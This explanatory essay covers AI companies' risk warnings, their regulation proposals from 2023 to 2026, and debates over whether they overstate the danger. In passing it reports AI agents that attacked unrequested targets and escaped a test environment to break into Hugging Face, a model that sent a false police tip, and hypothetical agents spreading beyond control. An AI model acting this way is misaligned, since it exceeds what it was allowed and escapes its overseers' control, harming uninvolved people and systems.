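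Six days later Altman and two colleagues proposed an international inspectorate, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should face no licences or audits.

On 30 May Altman signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. It was the most serious claim about AI's dangers that any of them had signed, but it included no call for a particular rule, so it placed no burden on anyone.

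### Laws the companies tried to change

European legislators were already writing the AI Act, whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* magazine published in June 2023, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not by itself high-risk. If the officials agreed, the strictest duties would fall on companies that built hiring or medical products with GPT-3 rather than on OpenAI. In May 2023, the month he testified to the Senate, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, then withdrew the remark within days.

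The final Act gave general-purpose models their own, lighter duties. The strictest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Regulators use this total as a rough guide to a model's power because they can know it before anyone tests the model.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, resembled what Altman had requested but was milder, because developers would not have needed permission in advance. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill would have cost small companies almost nothing.

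OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the sponsor that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and they largely did. The company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

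By 2025 OpenAI wanted less regulation than Altman had requested two years before. In March it asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures. In May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous".

Anthropic chose a middle course. Amodei later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires such disclosure for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI,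 Google and Anthropic had already published safety frameworks of the kind the law requires, so they had to change little to comply. Anthropic also supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### Two federal plans in June 2026

In early June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that would have overridden state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that OpenAI had specified the override in far more detail than how danger would be measured, what the thresholds would be or which bodies would assess the models. States would have given up their own rules for a system that policymakers still had to build.

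Anthropic made its proposal eight days later. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, had proved that AI could threaten national security, because it could find software flaws on a scale that endangered banks and infrastructure. He thought biological dangers might soon follow and that "serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind". He compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. He wanted outside testers to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four hazards: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block or withdraw a model. Altman had called this kind of premarket review disastrous a year earlier.

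Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as the essay, proposes rules for developers that meet two conditions. They must have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $400 million on research would therefore be exempt, however dangerous its model.

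The burden would still be uneven among the companies covered. If testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they would equal 4 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million and 0.04 per cent for one that earned $50 billion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* lists duties including a risk report every six months, incident reports within 15 days and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not shop around for a lenient one.

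Anthropic also wrote that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed, and should leave matters such as child safety to the states.

Amodei also warned that AI might put many people out of work permanently. He asked for wage insurance, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the job losses proved lasting, income support. He suggested paying for that support with higher taxes on capital gains or on "relevant companies", which would presumably include Anthropic.

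In August dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, published an open letter warning that there was a "limited window" to protect hospitals, water plants and the internet from cyberattacks carried out by AI. They asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals, utilities and local governments access to defensive AI. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and companies that sell AI could expect some of the money. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen replied that a threat serious enough for urgent public action was serious enough for binding rules on the companies that created it.

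### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, but that he now wanted to slow down.

The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successor. Amodei wrote that this had made progress "drastically faster" since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet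 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give third-party evaluators access like an employee's so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

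Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult without government support, because competitors cannot freely agree to limit their output. The plan was aimed at frontier companies, so small developers would have had no new duties. The burden would have fallen on the leading companies and on customers who had to wait longer for better models.

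Altman and Musk welcomed the essay, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which argued that companies should not be left to police themselves. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, disagreed with Amodei. President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. By late September, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that the most advanced models needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

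### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

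1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

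Any company large enough to train a frontier model can afford an audit team and a board committee. The accord created no legal duty or penalty, and only raised the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

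### The leaked bill

Three weeks later, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that the threat also had to be imminent. In June Anthropic had written of blocking models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring that the harm be imminent.

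A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary or political decisions, which Amodei had said he worried about. It also leaves the public exposed to any model whose danger is serious but not provably imminent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that AI safety campaigners said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft's "sensible policies", and the company then promised to revise it.

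Amodei answered the critics in a December post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reproduced in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He admitted that the company should not have presented the document as if it were a finished bill, and that its clauses overriding state law were too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He said the company had always backed the strongest rules that seemed politically possible, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety campaigners had attacked it for this.

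### Two proposals on one day

By then Amodei had made his most detailed request, five principles for legislation set out on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI*, a newsletter summary (Parekh, 2026).

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
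2. Government agencies, or testers that they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or stop a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
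5. An agency would block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under the June plan, a company could train whatever it liked and faced a decision only when it wanted to release the result. The second and fifth principles would let the government stop it earlier, which Parekh calls "something close to a license to train". Altman asked for something similar in 2023, but Amodei described the tests and the agency's powers in more detail.

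The waiting period could burden a leading company more than any of the other four rules. If the company produced a significantly better model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half of that time, although it could still use the model for safety research. If the rule applied equally to every frontier company, their order would not change. But trailing companies not covered by the rule could catch up, and so could Chinese developers, whom American law cannot reach directly. Amodei therefore also asked for tighter controls on exports of AI chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, would bear part of the cost of those controls.

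Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for research, which would have hurt Nvidia directly. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he preferred blocking unsafe models, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. He suggested that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body, could decide when a pause was justified.

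On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals were rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and it adopted a 14-day waiting period, at most a quarter of the one it wanted Congress to impose. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the training delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

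Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on AI to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

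The companies did not specify a waiting period, an enforcement mechanism or any role for government, so nobody can say who would bear the burden or how large it would be. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies agree on numbers, but as of 30 November they had not. OpenAI had at least accepted one real restriction by pausing training of its most capable models in September.

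### Harms the companies would have to pay for

The rules these companies asked for mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened. The companies have been less forthcoming about harm to current users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in a court filing that his "misuse" of the chatbot had caused or contributed to the harm.

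Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Such policies would spread the cost over every chatbot company instead of leaving OpenAI to bear a judgment alone.

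Incidents have also reached the public slowly. On 29 September, the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions whose impact it called minimal. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) quotes the police calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Some of the delay occurred because Anthropic had not noticed the incident, and a company that misses its own models' behaviour for weeks cannot be sure how much else it has missed.

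Anthropic's latest position on liability is the more generous to victims. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that federal rules should leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that companies should be liable when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Under that standard, a person harmed by a carefully built model would bear the loss, while strict liability would make the company pay even if it had been careful.

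Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk had again pushed aside present dangers, such as the military use of AI to kill people. The article, which ABC News carried, also lists mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres among those dangers.

### Companies that dismiss the risk

Other companies have played down the dangers and resisted regulation, as industries under suspicion usually do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". Meta opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models. It also set up a political fund to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Yet Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord, and by then Meta had disclosed that one of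 its models had reached beyond its test environment.

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "category error". In 2025 the firm helped to start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in initial commitments. The fund wants one national AI framework in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Greg Brockman, another founding donor, later signed the accord and wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits with Altman. On the other side of the dispute, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

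Nvidia profits from every company that trains a model, whatever that company thinks of the danger. Huang has argued that American limits on chip sales help Chinese chip makers, and that each country's developers should be able to build on Nvidia's technology. In the week after Amodei's second essay, he briefed two House committees in private and was due to appear in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

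| Company | Hazard stressed | Hazard played down | Rule sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI that improves itself, lasting job losses | Its own models' unauthorised actions, whose impact it called minimal | Disclosure laws in 2025; in 2026, mandatory testing, power to block models and a waiting period, for frontier companies only |
| OpenAI | Extinction, loss of human control, cyberattacks | Harm to ChatGPT users | A licence in 2023; no prior approval in 2025; in 2026, a federal law overriding the states', then limits agreed among companies |
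| Meta | Little beyond the dangers listed in the accord | Takeover by AI | No SB 1047; voluntary controls |
| Nvidia | Chinese chip makers gaining from American export limits | The need to slow AI development | Fewer limits on chip exports; voluntary controls |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Regulation that holds back American start-ups | Extinction | One national framework in place of state laws |

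## Whether AI companies overstate the danger

People who distrust the AI companies' warnings disagree about what the companies gain from them. Some suspect that the warnings advertise a powerful product, others that they draw attention away from harms AI already does, and others that they are meant to get competitors banned. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all three suspicions "clearly false" and says he thinks the companies' leaders believe their own warnings.

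### Four explanations

According to the advertising theory, warnings of danger help sell AI. In Alexander's paraphrase, software clever enough to wipe out humanity can surely handle office work. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, joked that existential risk is Anthropic's marketing department. The Associated Press article that ABC News carried suggested a more specific motive, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed new capital before listing on the stock market and the alarm let them present themselves as the cautious leaders of their industry.

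Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, thinks AI companies want to change the subject. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in early 2023, and that talk of future catastrophe made those problems look small. Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, similarly argues that the change of subject puts Silicon Valley "in a more comfortable position".

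Others suspect the companies of seeking rules that hurt competitors. Karpf wrote that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would make the whole industry do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks has his own reason to play down the danger, because he belongs to an administration whose deals with Silicon Valley have tied the economy more closely to the companies' success.

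Alexander's explanation is sincere belief. Each theory leads us to expect different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings that stress how capable the products are, timed to sales or fundraising | The same warnings years before there was anything to sell |
| Distraction | Listeners who care less about present harms after hearing about future ones | Companies accepting liability for present harms |
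| Shutting out rivals | Requests for rules that cost rivals more than the company | Requests for rules that slow the market leader |
| Sincere belief | The same fears in private, and people giving up money because of them | Warnings that fade when a law comes close |

A company's leaders may at the same time believe a warning, enjoy the publicity and prefer the version of a rule that hurts them least.

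### Whether outside experts worry as much

Alexander argues that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so not everyone with a financial interest in AI is alarmed about it.

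Survey answers about the risk of extinction from AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on 2,778 researchers who answered an earlier survey in October 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. According to the study's 2024 preprint, one version of the question asked only about people failing to control AI, and another set a limit of 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the most general version, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average.

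The same survey shows how inconsistent these forecasts are. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of machines being able to do every job at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Most respondents were also optimistic, with 68 per cent thinking good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

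A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of 4,260 researchers, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits, according to Tech Brew (2025). The survey also included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted the answers by hand and reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named the problem of keeping AI under human control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent.

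The two results are compatible if researchers think extinction is possible but far away. Even so, someone who expected a one-in-ten chance of extinction would hardly worry more about fake news, so some of the probabilities that Grace's team collected are probably guesses from people who had to give a number. The London survey does support Alexander on one point, that working for an AI company does not seem to make researchers more fearful. The share who worried most about existential risk was about the same in companies as in universities.

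Two other surveys found more concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 per cent of the experts agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the least concerned knew the least about ideas from safety research. But people who already worry are more likely to read about safety, so reading may not have caused their worry. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks late in 2025 and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The study counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would meet that definition.

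Some people inside the companies rate the danger much higher than the typical outside researcher does. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI's goals in line with people's, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Trent. The median researcher in 2023 gave 5 per cent, with no deadline. Hubinger's estimate looks like an overstatement by that independent standard, but the researchers of 2023 badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. They placed solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, among the tasks AI would take longest to manage. By 2026, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) remarks in *Contra Scott on SURA*, AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The researchers may also have been wrong about how soon AI becomes dangerous.

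If independent experts share a fear, the companies did not invent it, but that agreement does not explain why a company chooses to voice it. In Yandle's story of the laws against Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists sincerely supported the laws and the bootleggers profited from them.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is based on when Amodei made his statements. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion of AI strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI's dangers. The transcript is 62 pages long. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. His essays of autumn 2026 ask for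 much the same thing.

The most useful evidence comes from a private meeting, where there were no customers to impress. Alexander cites a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to its executives that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Nine years later, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits. He may have changed his mind, but a colleague's early sincerity doesn't show that Brockman is sincere. Karpf likewise believes that Amodei means what he says but that Altman and Musk do not.

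Daniel Kokotajlo also risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private.

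If Coxon is right, the companies' public claims are weaker than their private beliefs, which is the reverse of what the critics allege. This is one former employee's account, though Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was correct. As of July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Most of them presumably profit when their employers do. It is hard to imagine so many people joining a pretence, but signing a petition for tools that do not yet exist required very little sacrifice.

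People can sincerely overstate a danger. Someone who already feared AI was more likely than most to join a company founded to make it safe, so concern about AI inside Anthropic may be high because of who applied. The organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard saw the same effect in their audience, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 per cent before the discussion began, ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023.

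### Why a sincere request can still favour the company

Alexander himself has explained why an honest believer might want a particular company to win. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) argues against the idea that companies and employees worried about AI should simply stop work and raise the alarm ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, but if that fails, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible. They could then pause together, use their lead for safety research and release their most powerful AI just before less careful rivals caught up.

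Anyone who accepts this has an ethical reason to favour rules that keep Anthropic in front. Those rules would hold back competitors just as much as rules Anthropic had sought out of greed. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and calls Alexander one of his heroes, compares the plan with an openly domineering one from an American technology entrepreneur. He finds the tone very different but the two plans "basically the exact same thing".

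Some of Anthropic's requests fit the theory that companies overstate danger to shut out rivals. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), an opinion article by Jon Decker of the advocacy group American Commitment, says that Anthropic lobbied for limits on exports of Nvidia's chips and wanted to keep Americans from using Chinese AI products. Decker is hostile to the company, and Anthropic's stated concern was the theft of intellectual property. But banning a company's products helps its remaining competitors, which is why Reynolds drew the same suspicion when it asked for a ban on open e-cigarettes.

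Other requests fit the theory badly. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September ideas "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Ten weeks later Amodei proposed a waiting period that could burden a leading company more than those behind it, and Anthropic postponed its next round of training by six weeks. That delay does not refute Karpf's observation in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Amodei seems willing to accept some burdens on Anthropic as long as they do not threaten its position as a leading company.

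OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with a steady belief in the danger. Altman asked for AI licensing in 2023, when no bill was close to passing, but in 2025 he said that requiring prior approval would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the danger or about the government's competence. A company that wanted credit for requesting licensing, but did not want to be licensed, would have acted the same way.

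The industry as a whole mostly argues against regulation instead of warning about AI's dangers. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways in which companies bend regulation to suit themselves and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. If companies captured regulators mainly by frightening them, fear should have ranked near the top. But Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. They also published it in May 2026, before the loudest warnings, and their sample includes companies such as Meta and Amazon that never relied on talk of extinction.

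Critics can worry about concentration without settling the question of the companies' motives. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. The digital rights group Fight for the Future thinks the danger is real and the companies are untrustworthy. In its *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, asks lawmakers to listen to independent experts and avoid "entrenching the largest players".

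### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw people's concern away from present harms, as the distraction theory claims. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society or praised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but did not make them worry less about present harms, which concerned them much more in any case.

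That is good evidence about members of the public who read a few headlines, but it doesn't settle what happens in a parliament, where lobbyists compete for limited time. Kayser-Bril, whose evidence is about politicians, notes that American documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 left societal collapse off their lists of AI risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement that Altman and Amodei had signed, and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He writes that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

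The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT had appeared by then and changed what people thought AI could do. European governments also had ordinary economic reasons to want a lighter law. The final Act put its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the most powerful models, the ones the warnings were about, so if the companies hoped that talk of extinction would spare them regulation in Europe, they did not fully succeed.

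Ringer (2026) argues in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* that companies create a subtler distraction when they talk about AI that might turn on humanity of its own accord, because this shifts the blame from themselves to their tools. Ringer's example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment after some of the tests proved too hard. OpenAI had built the agents, set the tests and chosen how to confine them. The 272 experts in the risk study seem to have resisted this shift, since they assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the dangers to developers and governments.

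### Two warnings that later evidence can check

OpenAI's 2019 warning overstated the danger of GPT-2. The company had withheld the full model, but was confident enough to release it after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. This was a weak test, because its staff could observe misuse only of the smaller versions that were already public.

The type of harm was real, though, and OpenAI warned of it early. By 2024 people had much better programs for writing false news, and misinformation was the third most common worry in the London survey, ahead of jobs. The warning also fits Alexander's account that Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, constantly insisted its work was too dangerous to release. But the warning would also have served as publicity, so the episode does little to show whether advertising or belief motivated it.

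Anthropic's claim in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could find software flaws on a dangerous scale has held up better so far. In July, Dawn Song, commenting on the employees' petition, wrote that two tests she works on, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that leading AI agents can discover and exploit flaws in real software. She was writing about frontier models in general, so this does not confirm Anthropic's claim about Mythos. The break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because it happened outside a test and involved a competitor's agents.

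Neither case confirms the more alarming part of the claim, that such models endanger banks and infrastructure. The damage at Hugging Face was small. If companies and governments repair the flaws in time, the banks will stay safe and critics will say Anthropic exaggerated. Amodei's September warning about a takeover of the internet is easier to check because he gave a window of 6 to 12 months, or March to September 2027. He said only that it could happen, so a year without one would weaken the warning but not refute it.

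Warnings from the companies have since become more specific. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control. Outsiders could look for such agents and count them, but they have no similar way to check an estimated probability of extinction.

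### What the June 2026 export controls cost Anthropic

Alexander's third argument is that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The best evidence for this is what happened to Anthropic in June. Amazon told the government that it had found a way to jailbreak one of Anthropic's models, or get past its safety limits. The Trump administration responded by imposing export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, restricting their supply to foreigners. Decker, a critic of the company, called the decision to halt the models "inexplicable".

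An administration official told Politico that Anthropic was "politically naive" and had brought the controls on itself. "You can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world", the official said, and then be surprised when the government gets involved. But the immediate cause was Amazon's report. A source told Axios that the controls might never have been needed if the government and the industry had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify alarm. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* adds that Trump had scrapped an earlier order under which companies shared such test results. The warnings probably made officials quicker to act, but they didn't cause the controls on their own.

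The first rule issued after Anthropic's warnings applied to Anthropic but not to its rivals. The company could not choose the rule or its timing, so warning of danger is a risky way to attack competitors. The meat packers had learned something similar when government inspectors began condemning their cattle.

The burden soon spread beyond Anthropic. By July the government had looked at Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models before their wide release, and other companies expected the same. Altman called the review "a very productive process". Decker writes that the government also put export controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but Axios mentions only threats, licensing requirements and negotiations. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

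This arrangement could help the large companies. A developer now has to negotiate with several agencies that sometimes disagree, and the federal centre that tests models has a $15 million budget but by one estimate needs $84 million a year. Companies with lawyers in Washington can manage these problems more easily than start-ups can. Decker fears a market in which only a few favoured firms are allowed to use the best models. So a warning that hurt Anthropic in June might still help it later, although a company seeking that advantage would not have planned it this way.

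Alexander's argument also proves less than he claims. Florida's interior designers and Louisiana's florists exaggerated dangers to protect their licences, which was reasonable because the rules they defended already existed and they knew exactly whom those rules kept out. A company can also benefit without a plan. Kayser-Bril doubts that the AI executives agreed on their strategy in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the extinction story worked and kept telling it.

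### How new the strategy is

Kayser-Bril calls the AI companies' conduct "radically new". The cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 asked for more research into present harm, whereas he argues that AI executives point to possible future harm. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance or size of a catastrophe.

He is right that the claim itself is extraordinary. Amodei and Altman warn that their companies' main product might kill everybody, and none of the earlier sellers told the public that about its own. Altria's sternest warnings were about a sideline, and DuPont turned against CFCs only when it expected to sell something else.

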